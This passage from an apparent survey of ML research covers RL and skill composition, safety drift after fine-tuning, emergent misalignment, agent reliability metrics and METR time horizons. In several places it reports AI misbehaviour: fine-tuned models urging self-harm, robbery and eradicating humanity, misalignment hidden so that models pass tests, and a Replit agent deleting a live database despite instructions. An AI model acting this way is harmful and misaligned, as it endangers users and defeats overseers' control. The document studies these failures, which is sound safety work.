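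Yuan and colleagues also found that their models could transfer the skill of combining to a second task without any RL on combined problems from that task, provided they already knew its separate skills. Next-token training on the same data produced neither result. According to a summary of *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, the pass@k gap between the models might shrink on easy problems, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but it widened greatly on difficult ones.

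Other researchers have had less success in using RL to teach models to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen two-part problems during fine-tuning learned through RL to solve chains of three to five parts. A model that had the separate skills but had seen no combined problems didn't improve at all. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL often raised accuracy on separate mathematical skills above 69%, but in almost all cases the models couldn't combine them. Accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

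Qu offers a likely explanation for the disagreement. Qu trained three small models on F and G until they performed each almost perfectly, then applied the same RL to all three, rewarding only complete solutions. Before RL, some copies of the models received 100 examples of combined problems. The table shows the percentage of 150 new combined problems that each model solved, averaged over three RL runs.

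| Model | Combined examples before RL | Before RL, 1 attempt | Before RL, 64 attempts | After RL, 1 attempt | After RL, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | None | 0 | 0 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4 | 18.0 | 45.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8 | 63.3 | 97.9 | 99.1 |

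Without combined examples, RL did not help the two Qwen models but taught Gemma to solve about half the problems. Qu then found in Gemma's logs that, before RL, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes probably gave RL something to reward. Similar luck might explain why Yuan and colleagues succeeded where *Select and Improve* reports failure, though nobody has tested this directly.

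Park, Kaur and Arora point out in *How Does RL Induce Skill Composition?* that combining skills is also easy to confuse with handling longer problems. A model that progresses from two-step to five-step chains may have learned only to continue for more steps. They therefore studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, and tracked success separately for each structure the arithmetic expression could take.

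### Reinforcement learning early in pretraining

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect of RL depends on the pretraining that comes before it. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematical, and applied RL to copies saved during pretraining. For the copy saved after 4 billion tokens, RL raised the single-attempt score on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%.

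RL also raised pass@32, so the model could solve more problems when given 32 attempts. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on worked solutions before RL, RL still improved single attempts but lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning narrows the range of solutions, and that people blame RL because it usually comes afterwards.

This is only a partial answer to Yue and colleagues, who also applied RL directly to base models in their mathematics experiments and still found narrowing. Their base models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to catch up, so the other group's test, which stopped at 32, could have missed the crossover. Some training runs on the early copies, between 4 and 10 billion tokens, also failed to improve, and the reported scores exclude them.

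Direct RL was less effective on harder, competition-style problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the pretraining data substantially increased the gain from RL, while quadrupling the model's size did not. RL can apparently widen the range of problems a small model solves, but how much it helps depends heavily on the model's pretraining data.

### Two proposals for settling the terms

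Li and Liu argue that researchers should stop treating fine-tuning as imitation and RL as discovery. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a limited budget. Elicitation makes behaviours in that set more frequent, and creation enlarges the set. Both fine-tuning and RL can do either, depending on where the example answers or the attempts come from.

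To show how far reweighting can go, they use an idea from physics called free energy. They treat a low score as high energy, and add a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training that minimizes the total gives each answer *y* the probability:

q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y) / β) / Z

- *p₀(y)* is the probability the base model gave that answer.
- *R(y)* is its score.
- *β* sets the strength of the penalty.
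- *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and *β* is 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by e⁵, or about 148. A base model that was right 1% of the time will then be right 60% of the time, so a large jump on a benchmark can come entirely from reweighting answers the base model could already give. If the base model was right once in a million times, the trained model will be right only about 0.015% of the time, and a probability of zero stays at zero.

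The formula explains the gains from RL better than its limits. Language models give almost every string of tokens some probability, so Li and Liu define support by what a model can reach in practice, not by whether a probability is exactly zero. Yue and colleagues also left the penalty out of their main comparison of RL methods and still found narrowing. RL is probably limited more by the fact that a model must generate a right answer before that answer can be rewarded.

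Li and Liu distinguish four situations:

- The base model already shows the behaviour regularly, and training makes it steadier. Much instruction following is like this.
- The behaviour is rare but turns up in repeated sampling, and training makes it common.
- The behaviour needs a chain of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling almost never completes. Search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps may get the model there.
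- The behaviour is out of reach until the model gets new information or a different kind of training.

Qu's scheme adds a second measurement. A tester first estimates how often the model produces complete solutions, using pass@k with the largest practical *k*. The tester then tests each component step separately and records the model's success rate on the weakest one. Together, the two results suggest what further training is likely to do.

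| Complete solutions | Component skills | Likely effect of RL |
|---|---|---|
| Turn up in sampling | Present | Amplification: RL makes them frequent |
| Rare or absent | Present | Limited by composition: RL works if it can find a few successes, and otherwise the model needs combined examples or partial rewards |
| Rare or absent | Missing | Limited by acquisition: the model needs to learn the missing skills first |
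| Turn up in sampling | Apparently missing | Unclear: the component test may be wrong, or the model may be using a shortcut |

Qu's experiment produced the case in the last row. Models that had learned F alone and then seen 300 combined problems could sometimes use G correctly inside a complete solution, but scored almost zero when asked to perform G by itself. Testing skills separately can therefore miss a skill that the model has only in context. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't yet show that measuring components improves predictions beyond those based on complete solutions.

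For real problems, which don't divide as neatly as strings of digits, Qu suggests giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it finishes. A model that usually finishes from the third step but never succeeds from the start probably has the later skills but can't reach the point where it would use them.

### What is left to definition

Most of the examples fit these schemes fairly well:

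| Example | Elicitation or creation | Position in Qu's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT following instructions | Mostly elicitation | Amplification |
| The 29 GSM8K problems | Elicitation | Amplification |
| Codex writing programs | Mostly creation, from new data | Limited by acquisition |
| Qwen3-1.7B combining F and G | Creation by the 100 examples, then elicitation by RL | Limited by composition, then amplification |
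| Gemma combining F and G without examples | Depends on the definition | Limited by composition |
| RL after 4 billion tokens of pretraining | Some of each | Between amplification and composition |

It is harder to tell whether training revealed or created the s1 model's abilities, because its training solutions came from a stronger model. Researchers could test this by giving the original Qwen model a few hundred attempts at the same competition problems. If it solved them by valid reasoning, the case that training revealed existing abilities would be much stronger. HuatuoGPT-3's medical training probably both revealed and created abilities, since some of the answers came from a stronger model.

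No experiment can settle whether RL revealed or created Gemma's abilities, because the answer depends on what counts as one ability. Before RL, Gemma solved none of the 150 new problems in 9,600 attempts, and afterwards it solved about half. If solving each problem counts as a separate ability, RL created many of them. But if the ability is the general method of applying one operation after another, RL made a very rare ability common, since Gemma had occasionally used that method on the training problems before RL.

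We face a similar choice about whether to count a combination of known skills as a new one. Yuan and colleagues do, so *f(g(x))* can be a new skill even if the model already knew *f* and *g*. This seems more reasonable than the alternative when the model couldn't produce the combination before and can apply it to other tasks afterwards. If a combination of familiar parts could never be new, hardly anything would be, since most mathematical proofs consist of familiar steps.

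The number of attempts a test allows should also depend on its purpose. A solution that appears once in 20,000 attempts is very unlikely to turn up in 64 attempts but almost certain to turn up in 100,000. A developer checking whether a model could help with cyberattacks should assume that an attacker will keep trying and test the results automatically, and so should count such a solution as available. A doctor who asks a question once gets only the answer the model produces on that attempt.

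## What else changes when a model is fine-tuned

Studies of fine-tuning usually measure the skill the researchers wanted to improve. But fine-tuning adjusts parameters that the model also uses for other tasks. Training a model on discharge letters or contracts may also change how it answers a request for a lethal drug combination, or whether it keeps a client's details private. A clinic or law firm that fine-tunes a model chosen for its good safety results needs to know whether those results still apply.

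### Safety drift

Developers use post-training to teach models to refuse harmful requests, and many safety tests measure how often a model complies anyway. Stanford HAI (2024) reported in a policy brief that fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples made ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat answer most harmful requests. Fine-tuning on several popular datasets with no harmful purpose also made models answer significantly more harmful requests.

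In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) looked for such unintended changes in 100 models. Some were medical and legal models already in wide use, and others were controlled adaptations of open models, tested alongside the originals. The researchers used both general and field-specific safety benchmarks. Well-meant fine-tuning caused large changes in measured safety, and models often improved on some benchmarks while getting worse on others. Khan and colleagues call the changes unpredictable and conclude that testing the original model is not enough to manage the risks of the adapted one. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeTune* that the results varied by benchmark even within a single model family.

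Medical models show how large the changes can be. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two medical versions of it on high-risk medical questions. The original gave unsafe answers 1.6% of the time, one medical version 4.8%, and the other, UltraMedical, 61.2%. A hospital could not have told from the original's score which kind of version it was getting.

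*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a quite different result for UltraMedical. In those tests, medical fine-tuning consistently improved safety in UltraMedical and worsened it in three other medical models, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because controlling a robot and answering a patient are different tasks. But a hospital that had seen only one result could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other task.

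A clinic also needs a model to do more than refuse harmful requests. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical text. The medical version did worse on all six safety measures, including how well it handled contradictions and how fairly it treated demographic groups.

For a law firm, the bigger worry may be confidentiality. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) finds, across six models and five fine-tuning datasets, that seemingly harmless fine-tuning can lead a model to share private information with tools or carry it from one context into another. The models still scored well on standard safety and usefulness tests, so the problem would not have shown up there. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, training on 5,000 pairs of real customer-service messages about bookings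 cut the average rate of strong refusals from 42.6% to single digits. The damage was worst when the messages still contained personal details, as the files of clinics and law firms usually do.

Fine-tuning on even a few harmless examples can make a model much more likely to comply with harmful requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes two specially aligned versions of Llama 3 that complied with none of the harmful test requests. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, they complied with 85.7% and 59.6% of them. Other skills the models had recently learned declined much less. The experiments in *DataShield* (2026) suggest that such models can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones but have become more inclined to comply.

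### How the result depends on the test

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on harmless tasks and then gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. The table shows the percentage of responses that Llama Guard, an automatic judge, rated harmful. The results for each task come from the version of the model that performed that task best.

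| Model | Before fine-tuning | After GSM8K (word problems) | After Science10k (science questions) | After ARC (multiple choice) | After BoolQ (yes or no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Scores before training are a poor guide to scores afterwards. Qwen-4B started with more than five times the harmful rate of Llama-8B, but after both had trained on GSM8K, their rates were nearly equal.

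The two highest figures, both from ARC, are probably misleading. ARC answers are single letters, and the Qwen models had learned this format so thoroughly that they often replied to harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard rated many of these meaningless replies unsafe, although they gave no help with the harmful requests. The replies do show that the models had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation.

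Changing the benchmark could also reverse the result. After training on GSM8K, Llama-8B scored as safer on one set of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench, and less safe on another, BeaverTails-Intent. Khan and colleagues found this kind of disagreement across their 100 models.

### Emergent misalignment

Safety drift mostly concerns harmful requests, but fine-tuning can also lead models to give harmful answers to ordinary questions. Betley and colleagues found this in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o and other models on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected. But GPT-4o also told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for eradicating humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Researchers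 call this emergent misalignment, using "emergent" in the broad sense of behaviour that nobody designed.

According to Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, the effect in that experiment was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the code was insecure but the request presented it as educational. So vulnerable code alone was not enough to cause the effect, and the model apparently learned something from the answer being a bad one to give.

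In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health and law, and had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested it with 44 unrelated prompts, counting responses that showed malice towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers, and no set of correct ones, produced broad misalignment. When a user needed money, the model trained on bad car-maintenance advice told them to rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder to notice in a training set.

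Domingues and colleagues compared eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and left out test questions from the same field as the training data. Because some behaviours were common before training, they measured each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

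shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model behaves badly 10% of the time before training and 55% afterwards, the shift is 0.45/0.90, or 0.5.

| Model | Average shift over all behaviours | Shift in deception | Change in general ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
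| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Size doesn't explain these differences. Part of Ministral's high figure may reflect lost ability, since a less competent model also gives more wrong answers. The training method, LoRA, may explain why Qwen3.8-27B was not affected. LoRA trains a small number of added parameters and keeps the original ones fixed, and in this model it didn't modify many of the components that carry information between tokens. The researchers also trained the models on good answers to the same prompts for 12 of the 13 datasets, and the average shift was close to zero. But they trained each combination only once, so some of the gaps between models could be due to chance.

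Most earlier studies used a few questions from Betley and colleagues' original work and reported a single rate. On eight of those questions, the insecure-code dataset scored an average of 0.00 across these models, but the fuller test showed a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

### A character the model already had

The leading explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate the many kinds of people who appear in its training text, including malicious and sarcastic ones. When a developer then fine-tunes the model on bad advice, strengthening a character who would give such advice is an easy way to lower the loss. That character also behaves badly in other situations, so the model does too.

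Wang and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder, which other researchers have used to look for the effects of reinforcement learning. Of its 2.1 million features, they found ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The one with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them, which is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour.

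Wang and colleagues found evidence that fine-tuning does more than remove safety training. Training on bad advice made a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests about as misaligned as the ordinary version. They also produced misalignment through reinforcement learning, in which the scores carry very little information, so the broader bad behaviour was probably already easy for the model to reach. In that respect, emergent misalignment resembles elicitation, except that nobody was trying to bring the behaviour out.

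Researchers still disagree about why this happens. Domingues and colleagues list rival explanations, some based on the intentions implied by the data and others on the training process itself, and note that each rests on different models and data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions whether the generalization is surprising, since examples that look unrelated to people may have similar internal representations in the model.

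### Preventing and reversing the changes

Early results suggested that emergent misalignment was easy to undo. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on secure code after it had been trained on insecure code. About 120 examples reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, which came from one ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5%, though on a broader set of tests some bad behaviours remained above their original levels.

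In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice, and 40 safe examples seemed to repair it and protect it from further misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. Their experiment used a different model and different data from OpenAI's, so it doesn't refute the OpenAI result, but it shows that a quick repair may depend on superficial features of the data.

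Domingues and colleagues say that preventive methods reduce emergent misalignment but don't eliminate it. They also cite work in which interventions only hid the problem, so the models passed standard tests but misbehaved in particular contexts.

Preventing ordinary safety drift can also make a model less accurate. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which is meant to protect safety behaviour by restricting the changes made in fine-tuning. On science questions, its safest setting cut Llama-1B's harmful responses from 10.8% to 6.0% but lowered its accuracy from 55.4% to 46.3%. With Qwen-8B on the same task, that setting made both safety and accuracy worse.

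### From a tested model to an adapted one

Because so many products share a few models, it is tempting to test each model once and let everyone rely on the result. For an adapted model, the reasoning runs:

1. The original model passed a safety test.
2. Adaptation did not change the tested behaviour, or changed it only slightly.
3. The test covers the situations that the adapted model will meet.
4. So the adapted model is safe enough to use.

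People usually state only the first and last steps. The second is the unstated premise, and it is false for many of the models above, including UltraMedical. The third can fail even if nothing has changed, as when a law firm relies on a test of harmful requests that doesn't cover confidentiality.

To support the second premise, a developer would have to run one fine-tuning recipe on several models, with several random seeds for each, and test every model the same way before and after. If the scores barely changed in any run, the developer would have some reason to trust the recipe on similar data. The tests would also have to resemble the intended use. Gulati and Raval, in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, fine-tuned a model on harmful data and measured 41% misalignment with text alone but 71% when the tests included images. A clinic that uses scans would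 therefore need tests with images.

Knowing how much a model was fine-tuned doesn't replace these measurements. Fine-tuning on 100 examples can undo most of a model's refusals, but this is far less training than the EU's threshold for treating whoever modifies a model as its provider. Avoiding fine-tuning doesn't remove the problem, since Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite evidence that retrieval can also change a model's safety.

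### Whether re-testing is worth the trouble

One reply is that most fine-tuning is benign, and the data partly support this. In the table of four small models, training raised the harmful rate by more than three percentage points in only 3 of 16 cases, and two of those were the cases with single-letter answers. Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o also appeared only when subtly wrong health answers made up about a quarter of the training set, or insecure code about three quarters. A hospital that checks its training data should have much less bad data than that, although Wang and colleagues warn that deliberate poisoning can work with far smaller amounts.

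But benign intentions don't guarantee a benign result. The 100 Alpaca examples were harmless. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on harmless answers about aesthetic preferences and judged 5.9% of its coherent answers misaligned, compared with about 4% in another group's study of insecure code. Even if large failures are uncommon, a developer can't predict them from the purpose of the training.

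A basic re-test after fine-tuning takes little work, because a language model can do the grading. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), an automatic grader of answers to patients agreed with clinicians on 88.8% of a sample. That is accurate enough to catch a jump from 1.6% to 61.2%, but a rise from 5% to 7% could easily be a grading error. Small differences are also hard to interpret because seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up can alter safety results, as Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). A clinic should therefore test the exact copy it plans to use, and test again if it repeats the training or the provider updates the model.

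The expensive part is writing tests for the work the model will actually do and having experts read the answers. Those tests should include harmless questions that sound alarming. For example, a palliative-care nurse who asks about morphine doses needs an answer. Seth and colleagues score such questions separately because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look perfectly safe.

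## What reliability means and how it differs from ability

Reliability is the extent to which a system performs acceptably every time under the conditions of its use, with failures that are foreseeable and limited. Suppose a clinic tests the exact version of a model it plans to use, and the model answers 80% of the test cases correctly. That score measures ability. To judge reliability, the clinic would also need to know whether the model would get the same cases right tomorrow, whether it would give the same answer to a nurse who worded the question differently, and whether its mistakes are trivial or dangerous.

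### The engineering definition

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the chance that a system will do its job without failing for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, explain why this definition is hard to apply to AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it isn't obvious what counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance all the requests and web pages an agent will encounter, and its operating conditions change whenever the software around it changes.

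In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) think engineers can still use the definition if they state what counts as a failure, which conditions the claim covers, and what evidence supports it. The evidence may no longer be valid when the model, prompt, tools or documents change. Pan and colleagues count unsound reasoning as a failure even if the final answer is right. They also count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person, although an ordinary accuracy test would give it no credit.

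They also apply the definition to the whole system. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The result is wrong even though no single component seems to have failed.

### Four things to measure

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries assess reliability, and found four recurring concerns. They turned these into twelve metrics, each ranging from 0 to 1. The table gives a main formula for each concern.

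| Dimension | Question | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the system get the same result when it repeats a task? | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Robustness | Does it still work when the wording or conditions change? | Accuracy after the change ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will be right? | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is its confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
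| Safety | How often does it break a rule, and how badly? | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations) |

None of these is the same as accuracy. A system whose accuracy falls from 90% to 72% when users reword their requests scores 0.8 for robustness, while one whose accuracy stays at 40% scores 1.

Predictability has two parts. A system is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A system that reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the mistakes.

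The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide a rare catastrophe, but their safety score can hide one too. An agent that commits minor violations (severity 0.25) in 10% of tasks scores 0.975, the same as one that commits the most serious violations (severity 1) in 2.5% of tasks. A hospital should look at frequency and severity separately.

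### Two systems with the same accuracy

Two hypothetical systems are both right 80% of the time on a set of 100 tasks. System A always solves the same 80 tasks and always fails the other 20. System B has an 80% chance of solving any task on each run, independent of its other runs.

For System A, p is 1 on 80 tasks and 0 on the rest. Since (2 × 1 − 1)² and (2 × 0 − 1)² both equal 1, its consistency is 1. For System B, p is 0.8 on every task, so its consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

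| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| At least one of five runs succeeds (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |
| All five runs succeed | 80% | 33% |
| Most of five runs succeed | 80% | 94% |

A hospital should prefer System A if staff can recognize in advance the 20 tasks it fails. If those are all questions about children, for example, the hospital can use System A only for adults, and it will be right every time on tasks like the remaining ones. Any of System B's answers might be wrong, so staff would have to check them all.

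The choice is much less clear if nobody can tell which tasks System A fails. Asking System B the same question five times and taking the most common answer would raise its accuracy to at least 94%. Repeating the question wouldn't improve System A's accuracy, because it makes the same mistake every time, and the agreement between its answers may reassure the person checking. If its failures all concern patients with kidney disease, it also harms the same group repeatedly. Consistency alone is therefore not enough, since a system that fails every task on every run also scores 1.

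The score also depends on the number of runs. With only five runs per task, as Rabanser and colleagues used, System B would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, because so few runs sometimes agree by luck.

### Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026; the oldest included GPT-4 Turbo, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service, including refunds and booking changes. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

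They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some tool calls fail. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the two years, but overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Even the newest models often failed tasks they had solved on another run. Most agents handled failed tool calls well, so it is surprising that several lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA when only the wording of the task changed.

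Models, especially Claude models, became noticeably better at estimating how often they succeed (calibration). On GAIA, however, they did not get better at picking out their failures (discrimination), and some recent models got worse at it. The newest models also broke far fewer rules. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

This is the best evidence so far that ability and reliability can improve at different rates, though it comes from two benchmarks, each run with one software set-up. A language model judged the safety violations. The conference version, published later in 2026, corrects a mistake in how an earlier draft calculated consistency, but it predates GPT-6 Astra.

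In the newer tests, larger models were generally better on calibration, robustness and safety, and reasoning models were generally more reliable than others. On consistency, however, smaller models often matched or beat larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. A stronger claim that Zhou and colleagues made in *Nature* in 2024 is therefore no longer a good general description. They reported that larger language models, and models trained further to follow instructions, had become less reliable in some respects, partly because they gave plausible wrong answers where earlier models had avoided the question.

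Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate study because current models are far from always right on realistic tasks, and people keep giving them harder ones. They accept that a model that was always right would also be perfectly consistent. Separate study is therefore harder to justify for narrow jobs that models already do almost perfectly. How much reliability is enough also depends on who checks the work. A coding assistant that is right 90% of the time can be very useful to a programmer who reviews its suggestions, while the same rate could be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds unsupervised.

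### Small errors over many steps

Reliability matters more for agents because one early mistake can spoil a long task. If every step has to be right and errors are independent, the probabilities of getting each step right multiply, as they do for the tokens in an answer that must be entirely correct. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99^100), and it would be more likely to fail than succeed at tasks of 69 steps or more. To complete 90% of 100-step tasks, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right.

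The formula underestimates the success rate of an agent that can correct its own mistakes. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its rate of uncorrected errors drops from 1% to 0.1% per step, and it completes the 100 steps about 90% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes recent progress on long tasks mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

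Some steps, however, can't be undone. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A second agent could check such steps first, but it adds less protection than it seems to if it uses the same model. Two independent checkers that each miss 1% of errors would both miss only 0.01%. But Pan and colleagues point to experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their error rates greatly underestimates how often both fail.

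### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit organization that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take when they succeed.
2. The model attempts each task, usually six times.
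3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can work on its own. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person.

In METR's original results, the length of task that leading models can complete doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR warns that its earlier tasks can't reliably measure this length above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

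The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the older test set had few tasks that long. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

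The 50% horizon measures ability, but few people would rely on a system that fails half the time for anything important. At higher success rates, the horizon is much shorter. GPT-5, released in 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, the 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes. It was shorter because tasks of the same length differ so much. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest, so on most of them it behaved more like System A than System B.

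METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's curve that far would put its 99% horizon at around half a minute, though nobody has tested whether the curve holds there. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at a similar pace to those at lower rates, but they start from a much lower level.

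Models also do worse on ordinary work than on METR's tidy, self-contained tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate was 35%. Success rates also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

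Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, horizons based on METR's results are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work. The figure is probably less precise than it seems, since Naam estimated the METR-based horizons from other benchmark scores. But a large gap is plausible, because real tasks are often unclear and need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. A long horizon on software therefore doesn't establish a long one on diagnosing patients or preparing a case for trial.

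### Why models guess

A person who relies on a model needs to know when not to trust it. Hallucinations make this difficult because the model confidently states things that are false or that the cited source doesn't support. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

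Kalai and colleagues trace the problem partly to pretraining. They compare writing a true statement with recognizing one. A model can be used to test whether a statement is valid by accepting any statement to which it assigns a high probability. If that test can't separate true statements from false ones, the model must also produce false statements. They prove that it does so at a rate at least about twice the test's error rate, provided that plausible wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model is well calibrated.

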